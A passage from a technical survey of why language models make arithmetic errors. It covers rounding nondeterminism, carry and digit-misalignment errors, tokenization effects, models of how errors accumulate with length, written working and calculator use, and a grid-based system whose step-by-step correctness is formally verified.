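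### Training for wider margins

If narrow margins make a model sensitive to rounding, training could widen them. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried this by adding a penalty to the usual training objective:

penalty = max(0, m − (z₁ − z₂))

Here z₁ and z₂ are the two highest logits, z₁ − z₂ is the margin, and m is the target margin in training. A token with a margin above m has no penalty. They set m to twice the size of a shift that only one measurement in a thousand exceeded. Setting m equal to that shift would already have covered it, because they had measured shifts in the margin itself rather than in single logits.

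They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, with and without the penalty. The penalty reduced the number of changed tokens by 35%, from 197 to 128, and the share of solutions that differed between single requests and batches from 53.8% to 38.1%. But it also reduced the share of correct answers from 35.9% to 33.1%.

The training made changes less frequent but did not eliminate them, because the penalty only discourages narrow margins and the shifts from the hardware stayed as large as before. The median margin at the remaining changes was 0.125 with or without the penalty. The benefit disappeared on programming tasks.

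The penalty applies to the model's top two tokens, whether or not the first is correct. The usual objective still favors the right answer on the training problems, but the penalty alone would reward a model for choosing a wrong 9 by a wider margin.

### When low precision limits the calculation itself

Rounding also affects arithmetic in a way unrelated to differences between runs. A network that keeps too few digits may be unable to hold the intermediate results a calculation needs, regardless of the order in which it adds.

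Feng and colleagues' proof that low precision limits multiplication and the addition of many numbers relies on the simpler task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains more ones than zeros. Adding up the digits would give the answer, but a fixed-depth network of reasonable size and fixed precision can't do that for strings of every length. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), these networks stay just as limited if they may also write intermediate steps whose number grows only with the logarithm of the input length. *Every Bit Counts* (2026) proves related limits on checking whether two strings are equal.

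Feng and colleagues also trained small transformers in BF16 and FP32. For sums of two numbers, accuracy stayed above 94% in both formats up to 32 digits. For sums of three binary numbers, accuracy fell sharply between 7 and 10 digits in BF16 but remained high in FP32. Multiplication showed a similar gap.

They also found that Llama 3.1 8B was almost 20 percentage points less accurate on longer sums of three numbers with its weights compressed to four bits than in BF16. This supports the theorem only indirectly, because the compression rounds the stored weights, whereas the theorem limits the precision of the activations.

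One experiment in *Same Request, Different Answer* separates the effect of rounding a model's weights from the effect of the software that calculates with them. The four-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B took a different path in 81.9% of the multi-step tasks when the server reused stored values. With 16-bit kernels, the same rounded weights did so in 33.4%, close to the original 16-bit model's 37.5%. Most of the extra variation therefore came from how the software calculated with the compressed weights. The 16-bit kernels made the results more repeatable but couldn't restore the precision the weights had lost in rounding.

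### Repeatable answers and correct answers

Some errors recur even when sampling is on. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong in one test problem. In a probability problem that Xu and colleagues examined, Qwen3-8B typically divided by 32,767 instead of 32,768, and all 128 of its sampled solutions in one pass were wrong.

Whether an answer is repeatable and whether it is correct are therefore separate questions:

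| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Reproducible** | 36 + 59 = 95, when 95 is far ahead of every other candidate | 35 × 43, when the model gives the same wrong product instead of 1505 each time |
| **Not reproducible** | The two angles add up to 180 degrees, but another run gives 120 | The two angles add up to 120 degrees, but another run gives 180 |

Batch-invariant kernels make an answer repeatable, but they don't make it more likely to be correct. *Same Request, Different Answer* made 1,300 comparisons between fresh and reused values on a school mathematics test. Only 20 answers changed between right and wrong. Of these, 13 were right only with the reused values and 7 only with the fresh ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. Batch-invariant kernels would give the geometry problem the same answer every time, but their order of addition could determine whether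 that answer was 180 or 120.

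## How errors build up over long numbers

A model that gets almost every short sum right can still fail on many long ones, because each extra column adds another chance of error. How quickly accuracy falls depends on which mistakes the model makes and on whether one mistake makes others more likely.

*AI-rithmetic* tested seven systems on sums of numbers up to 100 digits long and found thousands of such mistakes. Bie and colleagues told the models to write only the answer. When scoring the answers, they ignored commas and surrounding words but required every digit to be right. Some of these models can reason privately before they write, and the paper doesn't specify how much of this the settings allowed.

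### Shifted numbers and close carries

Most of the mistakes were of two kinds. In a close-carry error, the model carries a 1 from a column that totals 9, or fails to carry from a column that totals 10. The total includes any carry into the column. In 256 + 142, the tens total 9, so an answer that starts with 4 instead of 3 has a close-carry error. In 147 + 255, the tens total 10 with the carry from the units, so an answer that starts with 3 instead of 4 has one too.

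In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted by one or more places. The correct sum of 555555 and 123456 is 679011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched the sum produced by any shift of up to ten places. They didn't require a longer match because models tend to make further errors after a misalignment.

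A random answer would pass the misalignment test about 0.002% of the time. A random wrong digit would pass the close-carry test about 2% of the time. The models' mistakes passed one or the other far more often:

| Model | Mistakes of either kind | Digits per token | Usual shift when misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | up to 3 | 3 places |
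| GPT-4o | 77.5% | up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | up to 3 | either direction |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 | 1 place |

The percentages are shares of each model's mistakes, not error rates. Claude Opus 4.1 mostly made close-carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers. The remaining mistakes included runaway answers, which were at least 50% longer than the correct sum and sometimes had thousands of digits. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the others from 2025, so the figures don't describe models from late 2026.

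On numbers of 40 to 80 digits, answers with a close-carry error typically differed from the correct sum in only a few digits. Misaligned answers often differed in most digits, because the model adds the wrong digits together in every column after the shift.

### Digits in groups of three

GPT-5's accuracy on sums was clearly higher when the numbers' digit count was a multiple of three, especially for long numbers. Making both numbers one digit longer could therefore improve its accuracy.

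The tokenizer may explain this. GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, so it splits 52461 into 524 and 61, but 524613 into 524 and 613. The token 524 stands for 524 hundreds in the first number and 524 thousands in the second, so the model has to work out its value from how many digits follow. When a number's length is a multiple of three, all the groups are full and the last one always holds the hundreds, tens and units.

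To see whether other models behaved the same way, Bie and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to each model's misalignment rate at successive lengths. They found a peak at period 3 for GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, and none for the three models that read single digits. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's tokenizer, but its token-counting service adds one token for every three digits, as GPT-5's tokenizer does.

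Models that use single-digit tokens still misaligned numbers, and did so more often overall than the other models. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may help and that the harm comes from mixing tokens of different lengths. When models other than GPT-5 misaligned numbers, they were usually off by one token, which is three digit places for Claude and GPT-4o and one for Gemini and Gemma. This would happen if the model attended to a token next to the correct one, but nobody has traced these errors inside the models.

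Researchers knew of a related problem earlier. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sums of numbers with seven to nine digits, at temperature zero. They wrote each sum with and without commas. A comma gets its own token, so commas force the tokenizer to group the digits from the right:

| | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 208 0 | 8 302 080 |
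| Second number | 352 945 6 | 3 529 456 |
| Sum | 118 315 36 | 11 831 536 |

In the right-hand column, each group of the answer is the sum of the two groups above it: 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831 and 8 + 3 = 11. In the left-hand column, 830 + 352 = 1182, but the first group of the answer holds only three digits, 118. The 2 moves into the next group, where a carry from the lower digits makes it a 3.

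With commas, the accuracy of the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 rose from 75.6% to 97.8%, and that of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 rose from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, such as a space or a # sign, worked about as well. Separators that grouped digits from the left didn't help, so the extra tokens themselves weren't the cause of the improvement.

Nearly all the errors occurred when the sum had more digits than either number, as in the example. Without commas, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of those sums right. It always wrote the first three digits correctly, and in nearly all the wrong answers the fourth digit was wrong. In the example, the fourth digit is the 3, which depends on both a leftover digit and a carry. Singh and Strouse don't identify the mechanism, but such a regular error suggests that the model follows a systematic but flawed procedure.

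This mismatch can't explain why GPT-5 did better on numbers whose length is a multiple of three. When two random numbers have the same length, their sum is one digit longer about 60% of the time, whether or not that length is a multiple of three. The short last token in numbers of other lengths remains the more likely cause.

GPT-3.5 could also regroup the digits itself. When Singh and Strouse had it rewrite the problem with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when they supplied the commas. Using commas only in the answer helped less. The gap between the two groupings shrank in a later version of GPT-4 and grew again in GPT-4 Turbo.

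Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, got a similar gain without adding any characters. They changed only how the software split digits into tokens, without retraining Llama 3.1 8B. Grouping digits from the right raised accuracy on addition and subtraction of ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%, although the model had learned from text with digits grouped from the left.

Some developers now build tokenizers that group digits in threes from the right. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 400-billion-parameter model whose tokenizer splits 1234567 into 1, 234 and 567. The report cites Singh and Strouse's result as the reason.

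Grouping also affects how much a model must work out at once. To write 578 as one token, it has to settle all three digits in a single pass, whereas a model with one token per digit can settle them one by one. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, separated this effect from the effect of how a model reads numbers. They trained small transformers on three-digit sums in all four combinations of reading and writing, and wrote every number backwards so that each carry was available in time. The table gives the average accuracy of the five best checkpoints (saved copies of the models) for each combination:

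| Numbers in the question | Number in the answer | Correct sums |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Single digits | 100% |
| Whole numbers | Single digits | 98.6% |
| Single digits | Whole number | 98.9% |
| Whole numbers | Whole number | 85.3% |

Networks that wrote single digits learned quickly and reliably, whether they read single digits or whole numbers, while networks that wrote whole numbers often failed to learn. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that learning depends on how a network writes numbers and hardly at all on how it reads them. The last two rows support this only in part, because among the best networks that wrote whole numbers, those that read single digits did much better.

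Probes at the equals sign could identify all three digits of the answer by the last layer in networks that wrote whole numbers, but only the first digit in networks that wrote single digits. When the researchers switched to the normal digit order, where the first digit depends on carries from the right, the second digit also became partly readable. The probes identified it 29% of the time in networks that read single digits and 69% of the time in those that read whole numbers.

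Training scores a network only on the token it is writing, so nothing directly rewards it for fully working out the lower columns. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that this may be why models look ahead so unreliably when they carry, which they must do many times in a long sum.

### A separate risk at each close carry

The simplest account of accumulation treats every close carry as a separate risk. If a sum has n close carries and the model gets each one wrong with probability p, regardless of the others, then

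accuracy = (1 − p)ⁿ

Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 10 add up to 9 and 9 add up to 10, so 19% of columns are close when no carry comes in. When a carry comes in, the close pairs are the 19 that add up to 8 or 9. Two 40-digit numbers therefore have about 7.6 close carries on average. With p = 2%, accuracy is 0.98 to the power 7.6, or 86%. If all 40 columns had the same 2% risk, accuracy would be 45%.

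The AI researcher Yann LeCun applied the same formula in 2023 to every token a model writes, much as *Faith and Fate* applied it to every step of a calculation, and argued that very long texts would almost never be free of errors. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that tokens are not equally risky. They divide a text of m tokens into k hard ones, with error rate e₁, and the rest, with a much lower error rate e₂:

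accuracy ≈ (1 − e₁)ᵏ · (1 − e₂)ᵐ⁻ᵏ

The coin-flip model of addition is a special case in which the close carries are the hard tokens and e₂ is zero. Arbuzov and colleagues expect the number of hard tokens to grow more slowly than the text, so long texts would be more likely to be correct than LeCun's formula implies. Their paper draws on other people's measurements and doesn't fit the formula to any benchmark. In sums, however, the number of hard tokens grows in proportion to length, because close carries make up 19% of columns at every length.

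Bie and colleagues tested the coin-flip model on sums with exactly 15 close carries, which typically had about 75 digits. They kept only the sums that a model got right or in which it made a close-carry error, and set p to match the model's error rate on them. They then looked at where the first error fell. If the risks are independent, the chance that it comes after exactly i successful close carries is

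p(1 − p)ⁱ

With p = 10%, for example, the first error would fall on the first close carry in 10% of the sums, on the second in 9% and on the third in 8.1%. The observed positions of first errors often followed this pattern closely, and Gemma 3 27B matched it best. Several models made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry, which fits the finding that accuracy generally rises toward the end of a number.

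The test shows that errors are spread fairly evenly within sums of one kind. It doesn't show that p stays the same as numbers get longer, because the number of close carries was always 15. A model with p = 1% on 20-digit sums and p = 5% on 100-digit sums could also pass, but its overall accuracy would fall much faster than the formula predicts for a fixed p.

### Small errors that add up to a threshold

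Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose an explanation based on attention instead of carrying. At each step of a long addition, a model needs only a few tokens, such as two digits and a carry. They suggest that it also gives a little weight to tokens it should ignore, and that each of these adds a small error to the hidden state. The correct token still matches the hidden state best until the total error passes a threshold, after which a wrong token matches better.

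To turn this into a formula, they compare the real model with an imaginary one that performs the task perfectly. The model answers a problem correctly if the largest gap between the two models' final hidden states, at any point in the answer, is smaller than the threshold τ.

They assume that the gap can open up in q directions, and that its size in each direction follows a normal distribution with mean zero. The standard deviation is σc, where c is the length of the task, so it doubles when the length doubles. The accuracy is then the chance that the squares of q such numbers add up to less than τ²:

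accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here r = qσ²/τ² measures the noise relative to the threshold, Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and γ is the incomplete gamma function, which covers only part of the same integral. With q = 2, the formula becomes much simpler:

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

For r = 0.0001 and a length of 100, rc² is 1 and the accuracy is 1 − exp(−1), or 63%. The table compares this curve with independent errors that give the same accuracy at 100 digits, which requires p to be about 2.4% per close carry:

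| Digits | Threshold formula | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 91% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

If errors are independent, accuracy falls from the start as numbers get longer. Under the threshold formula, accuracy stays almost perfect at first and then drops steeply. Far beyond the drop, it declines more gently, falling to about a quarter of its value each time the length doubles.

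Raju and Netrapalli also considered treating the errors in each output token as independent, but this fitted the data poorly. They argue that errors in one answer should be related, because the model uses the same attention weights at every step. If it misreads a token early on, that can affect everything it writes afterward.

The formula was tested on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all of which reasoned before answering. The eight tasks were reversing a list, applying a chain of linear formulas, picking non-adjacent numbers with the largest sum, solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, adding decimal numbers in two ways, adding binary numbers, and multiplying 7869 by ever longer numbers. Each model usually received 200 problems at each length, and the tests used about 200,000 prompts in total.

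The formula matched the measured accuracy well in almost every case. The prompts for the Tower of Hanoi and the non-adjacent numbers spelled out a complete method, but accuracy still collapsed on long problems. The collapse followed the predicted curve, so Raju and Netrapalli attribute it to accumulated small errors rather than the breakdown of reasoning that *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) had suggested for the Tower of Hanoi. They also cite the good fits on the chain of linear formulas and on multiplication as evidence against the claim in *Faith and Fate* that transformers fail because they can't combine steps.

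With the fitted values, accuracy has already dropped to roughly 60% when the length reaches 1/√r. In plain addition, this happened at about 16 digits for DeepSeek R1, whose r was 0.0039. In the multiplication task, it happened when the second number had about 8 digits.

### Where the threshold formula failed

The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition, where accuracy rose and fell erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model uses different methods for different lengths, so no single pair of values for r and q can describe its accuracy.

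To check this, they wrote a prompt that avoided the word "addition" and prescribed seven steps. The model had to list the digits of both numbers, reverse the lists, pair up the digits, add each pair, carry, reverse the result and join it into a number. With this prompt, all three models followed the formula, and DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell to about 60% at a fitted length of 32 digits, up from 16.

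Misalignment could also explain both the failure and why the prescribed steps fixed it. Most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes in *AI-rithmetic* were misalignments, which shift a number by a whole place and so cause a large error at once rather than a small one that grows. The prescribed steps make the model pair the digits explicitly before adding them, which should prevent such shifts. Nobody has checked whether the erratic errors in this test were misalignments.

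Raju and Netrapalli also changed the multiplication prompt. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite both numbers as polynomials, so that 34 became 3x + 4, and multiply those. This labeled each digit with its place. Accuracy now fell to about 60% at 16 digits instead of about 7, and Flash did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the ordinary prompt. The labels may have helped the model ignore irrelevant digits, as the threshold account predicts, or they may only have kept the columns aligned.

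The good fits support the shape of the curve more strongly than they support the proposed mechanism. The formula assumes that the errors from different tokens are in the same direction, so their total grows in proportion to length. If the errors were unrelated, they would partly cancel, and their total would grow only with the square root of the length. Raju and Netrapalli tried both versions of the formula, and both fitted the data equally well.

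They prefer the first because it gives smaller values of q, which they interpret as the number of plausible wrong directions. But q was 0.56 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on addition with prescribed steps, and 0.56 can't be a count of directions. All the tests compared only answers, so they didn't directly measure errors in attention.

### Which account fits which test

Other experiments confirm the steep drop but don't favor one explanation. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet on repetitive tasks, without tools and at temperature zero where the service allowed it. The tasks were adding numbers, replacing each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet, and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics.

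In all 19 combinations of model and task, accuracy fell more steeply than it would have if errors were independent. Independent errors would reduce accuracy by the same factor with each added step. Accuracy collapsed at lengths ranging from 7 to 344 steps. The steep drop also appeared in the letter task, where each letter can be replaced without looking at the others, so carrying can't be the only cause.

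Hou and colleagues proposed a formula of their own, in which the error rate per step grows with the length N of the task:

accuracy = exp(−β₀ · N · αᴺ⁻¹)

Here β₀ is the basic error rate, and α is the factor by which it grows with each added step. With α = 1 the errors are independent. The fitted values of α ranged from 1.003 to 1.10. Even the smallest multiplies the error rate by about 2.5 over 300 steps. Three other two-parameter curves fitted about as well, and one of them was the best fit in 14 of the 19 cases. The data therefore establish that accuracy drops abruptly, but not which formula describes the drop.

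If each close carry had the same independent probability p of error, accuracy would show no cliff, because the number of close carries grows in proportion to length. The results of Bie and colleagues can still be right about the errors they cover. Their test of independence left out misalignments, whereas the accuracy curves in the other two studies include every kind of mistake. If misalignments become more common as numbers get longer, total accuracy will fall faster than it would from close carries alone.

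When a model writes a sum directly, each digit depends mainly on its own column and a carry, and errors are most likely at the close carries. The models that Raju and Netrapalli tested instead wrote out long working first, and could miscopy, skip or mispair a digit at any point in it. An early slip can make everything after it wrong, so separate risks at fixed points describe this process poorly.

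Both accounts may describe the same errors. If attention becomes less precise in longer prompts, p would rise with length, while the errors within any one sum would still be spread evenly. Measuring p at several lengths would test this, but Bie and colleagues report p only for sums with 15 close carries.

The difference matters to anyone who tests a model on short numbers and then relies on it for longer ones. Suppose a model gets 98% of 50-digit sums right. It should get about 96% of 100-digit sums right if errors are independent, but only about 63% under the threshold formula with q = 2.

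## What makes an answer exact: written working, calculators and checked steps

To write only the answer to 147 + 255, a model has to work out both carries before it writes the first digit. It can also write the steps first: 7 + 5 = 12, so write 2 and carry 1; 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, so write 0 and carry 1; 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Every digit of 402 is then already in the prompt, and the model only has to copy them. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought, and the survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as external working memory.

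Written working removes the errors that come from doing too much in one pass, but it adds steps, and the model can miscopy, skip or miscalculate any of them.

### Steps that are small enough

Written working helps only if the model can do each step in one forward pass. Kasliwal's small transformers, for example, failed when they had to add all the partial products in one step. For 983 × 43, one of them correctly wrote 36000, 2700, 3200, 240, 120 and 9, but gave their sum as 43992 instead of 42269. Kasliwal suggests adding them two at a time (36000 + 2700 = 38700, then 38700 + 3200 = 41900, and so on) but didn't test this.

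Division improved when the steps changed. In the first format, the model had to guess large multiples of the divisor, and it got 4% of 25 test problems right. Kasliwal then switched to school long division, which finds one digit of the quotient at a time, and changed the order of the training examples. The model then got 56% right. On a larger test, it solved 86.7% of the problems with a one-digit divisor but only 9.4% of those with a two-digit divisor, where each digit of the quotient is harder to find. Kasliwal sampled at temperature 1, so random draws caused some of the errors.

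*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models at temperature zero, so sampling played no part in the results. Each model received two numbers and a complete list of steps, such as "S₃ = S₁ + S₂" and "S₄ = S₃ − S₂". Average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95. Accuracy was about 24 percentage points lower when a step could use results from up to seven steps back than when it used only the most recent ones. Many failed answers stopped early, skipped steps or gave no result, so arithmetic errors were only part of the problem. The models also hardly ever corrected a wrong answer. Counting later answers in the same response as well as the first raised accuracy by 0.03 points.

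*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) separates the parts of such a task. Models looked up and added numbers almost perfectly when they didn't have to remember anything between steps, but made errors when they had to keep a running total over many turns. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the same experiments showed that errors already in the text made further errors more likely, regardless of model size. The effect disappeared in models that reasoned before each reply.

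The mistakes also cluster at a few kinds of step. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, tested four models on seven tasks and found that one or two types of error accounted for most failures in each task. In a task that required tracking a state through 50 actions, 78.6% of the errors came from recalling the wrong name. In written multiplication, one of the errors they examined was splitting a number into the wrong digits. At these steps, some attention heads promoted the wrong token, and switching off a single head often restored the right one. A program that chose when to do this raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy by 6.8 points. When the researchers gave the program the location of every error, accuracy rose from 41.7% to 61.3%.

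Repeating each step is another way to control errors. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had a model compute an MD5 checksum, in which one wrong bit spoils the result. The model took the most common of several attempts at each basic operation and kept the exact values through 196 dependent tool calls. If a model gets 99% of its steps right and its errors are independent, it would complete 196 steps without an error 14% of the time. Taking the majority of three attempts at each step would raise this to 94%.

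Voting doesn't help if the wrong answer is the most likely one. In the invented example from the beginning, the wrong 9 had a probability of 60% at temperature 1, so the majority of five attempts would be 9 about 68% of the time. At temperature zero all five attempts would normally agree, so the vote would add nothing.

Longer working also takes more computation and does not always improve the answer. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* compared two reasoning settings for Gemini, and the higher one used 21.3 times as many tokens but did worse on part of the test.

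### Moving the sum outside the network

With a calculator, the model writes an expression, a program evaluates it, and the software inserts the result into the prompt. The result no longer depends on the carries, partial products and stored numbers inside the network. But the model still has to decide to use the calculator, write the right expression and use the result. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) points out that a model with a calculator may still do small multiplications itself and get them wrong.

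Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, measured how much a calculator helps. They tested seven models on squares of numbers with 4 to 40 digits, which require only calculation, and on the word problems of GSMHard, which also require the model to find the right calculation. Each model answered every problem once without the calculator and once with instructions to use it. Five of the models scored as follows:

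| Model | Squares, without | Squares, with | Word problems, without | Word problems, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 100% | 72% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11% | 100% | 66% | 64% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1% | 100% | 62% | 57% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0% | 66% | 52% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% | 18% | 2% |

With the calculator, the first three models got every square right, but accuracy on word problems hardly improved or fell. Llama 3.2 3B corrected 10 of its answers to word problems when it had the calculator, but got 219 wrong that it had previously got right. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the limit of 512 tokens per response may have held back models that can reason at greater length.

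In a third test, the models chose whether to use the calculator. GPT-5.5 used it for every square, but also for 66% of a set of shorter products, although it got 99% of those right without it. Mistral used the calculator too little, skipping it for 305 of the 656 squares that it would have corrected.

Whether a model said it needed help didn't reliably predict whether it would use the calculator. On the word problems, GPT-5.5 rarely reported needing help but sometimes used the calculator anyway. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier to predict from a model's hidden state whether it would fail on its own. When the classifier determined whether to use the calculator, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on the word problems rose from 65% to 67%, but Mistral's fell from 51% to 43%. Mistral used the calculator much more often under this arrangement but used it badly, so predicting that a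 model will fail on its own is evidently not enough to decide whether it should use a calculator.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) isolates the decision to call a tool by changing only the size of the numbers, from sums such as 20 + 20 to products of numbers with 10 to 13 digits. Models also differ in how readily they run code. On mathematics problems chosen to encourage code use, *From Proof to Program* (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 ran code for 99.8% of problems and GPT-5 for 73.7%. Models that reason before answering used code much more than the others. When a solution called for a derivation, models sometimes gave the output of their code instead. That output can be exact for the cases the code tried without proving the general claim.

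### Giving the network the value of a number

Another remedy changes how numbers enter the network. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) puts a special token before each number, as in "[num] 14 apples". An ordinary token has a fixed embedding, but a small extra network computes the special token's embedding from the value of the number that follows. The digits stay in the text.

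The method is harder to apply to numbers that the model writes, because their value isn't known until the digits are written. For these numbers, the model derives the embedding from its current hidden state. Training it to do this requires two passes through the network for every example.

Dutulescu and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on numerical tasks with inputs of up to seven digits. They compared the new embedding with ordinary tokens and with an older method, in which the model first writes how many digits the answer will have:

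| Task | Ordinary tokens | Number of digits first | Value embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 68.7% | 63.3% | 72.4% |
| Addition | 66.0% | 53.3% | 68.2% |
| Multiplication | 24.5% | 54.5% | 36.7% |
| Division, as a fraction | 46.4% | 31.2% | 64.6% |
| Remainder after division | 7.6% | 0.0% | 5.1% |

The new embedding helped most with division. In multiplication it beat ordinary tokens but not the older method, and it didn't help with remainders. Nobody has shown that these gains carry over to a large pre-trained model. The wave probes showed that such models already store most numbers accurately, so a better input code would address one of their smaller sources of error.

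The way a number is encoded also favors some operations over others. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) discusses two earlier designs that fit an entire number into one token. xVal multiplies a learned embedding by the number's value, while FoNE uses sine and cosine waves like those that models develop during training.

The waves suit addition because the angle of a + b is the angle of a plus the angle of b. For a × b, the network has to multiply the angle of a by b, which is harder than adding two angles. For example, 7 sits at 252° on the period-10 circle, so 7 × 3 sits at 3 × 252° = 756°. That is two full turns plus 36°, the position of 1, the last digit of 21.

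### How accurate the leading models are

Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, tested ten language models on 100 sums and 120 products on 31 October 2026. There were 20 problems at each length, and the prompt asked for the exact integer. Six of the models scored as follows:

| Model | Sums, 10 and 30 digits | Sums, 100 digits | Sums, 300 digits | Sums, 1,000 digits | Products, 2 to 20 digits | Total |
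|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40/40 | 20/20 | 18/20 | 19/20 | 120/120 | 217/220 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40/40 | 20/20 | 19/20 | 17/20 | 120/120 | 216/220 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 40/40 | 20/20 | 18/20 | 9/20 | 120/120 | 207/220 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40/40 | 19/20 | 18/20 | 2/20 | 120/120 | 199/220 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40/40 | 10/20 | 0/20 | 0/20 | 99/120 | 149/220 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 30/40 | 8/20 | 1/20 | 0/20 | 82/120 | 121/220 |

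These models wrote out long reasoning before they answered. Mohsenvand set the reasoning effort of the top three to high, kept their default sampling instead of temperature zero, and allowed 32,768 tokens per reply, including the reasoning. He mentions no calculator or code in describing the set-up. The scores therefore show what written working can achieve, and they don't contradict the failures at 20 digits in 2025, when models were told to write only the answer.

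The top three models made errors only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Nine of Gemini 4 Argon's 13 errors were replies that reached the token limit, which allows only about 33 tokens per column for a 1,000-digit sum. Most of the open-weight models' failures also reached the limit. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 made seven errors between them, all in complete answers well within the limit. These answers looked just like correct ones but differed from the correct sum in 1 to 637 digits.

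Each model had one attempt at each problem, so the gap between 217 and 216 doesn't show that one model is more accurate. Even a model with a true error rate of 2% could unsurprisingly get all 120 products right. Testing more problems would give a more precise estimate of the error rate, but it couldn't rule out an error on the next problem.

### Arithmetic in three-cell steps

Sketchpad, the system that gave Mohsenvand's paper its title, solved all 220 problems. It uses Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that got only 23 of them right on its own, and just 3 when it reasoned first. Mohsenvand added trained weights equal to 1.2% of the model's size. An ordinary program, the runtime, lays out each problem on a grid, as a child would on squared paper, and shows the model an image of three cells at a time. The model reads them in one pass and returns a result, which the runtime writes on the grid before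 moving to the next three.

For 147 + 255, the steps are:

| Carry | Top digit | Bottom digit | Model's output | What the runtime writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blank | 7 | 5 | 12 | 2, carry 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 0, carry 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| blank | blank | blank | halt | nothing |

The carry cell holds everything the model needs from the previous steps, and the model doesn't read the rest of the problem or its earlier outputs. A thousand-digit sum uses the same kinds of view as this one, only more often, and a carry through 500 columns of 9 is no harder than a carry through one.

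There are few enough possible views to count. For addition, the carry cell is blank or 1, and each digit cell is blank or holds one of ten digits, so there are 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 views. Multiplication needs another 1,553, and subtraction and division together need 651, for a total of 2,446. These views also cover square roots and greatest common divisors. The model got 12 of the 2,446 right before training and all of them right afterward.

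### Why 2,446 checks are enough

Write c for everything on the grid at one moment, together with the position of the view. Let f(v) be the model's output for a view v, and T(v) the correct output. One step of the calculation is then

cₜ₊₁ = paint(cₜ, f(view(cₜ)))

where "paint" stands for writing the output and moving on. Mohsenvand's first theorem compares this run with one that uses the correct outputs T. The two runs agree at every step, for every problem, exactly when f(v) = T(v) for every view that a correct run can reach.

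The check is sufficient because the two grids start out the same and remain the same after every step, however long the calculation is. If they match after some number of steps, the view is the same in both. The model's output for that view is correct, so both grids receive the same digit and still match after the next step.

The check is also necessary, provided that different outputs always leave different marks on the grid. Each of these views arises in some problem, so if the model gave a wrong output for one, the run on that problem would go wrong there. Mohsenvand verified both theorems in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

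The theorem treats the network as a fixed function, so when the computer rounds numbers, it also requires that rounding not shift the logits enough to change the output. The smallest margin of any correct output was 3.02 logits, for 5 + 6 with no carry. By the margin rule for rounding errors, every correct output therefore stays correct if no logit shifts by 1.51 or more. The largest shift Mohsenvand found when processing views in batches was 1.09. Those batches were a random sample, so this part of the argument rests on measurement rather than proof.

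The result holds only for the version of the model that passed the check. When Mohsenvand compressed an earlier version to four bits, one margin went from +9.4 to −8.9, so a correct output became wrong by a wide margin. Each new device therefore needs its own check. The check took 3.5 minutes on a laptop.

### Why no finite test is enough for a chain of thought

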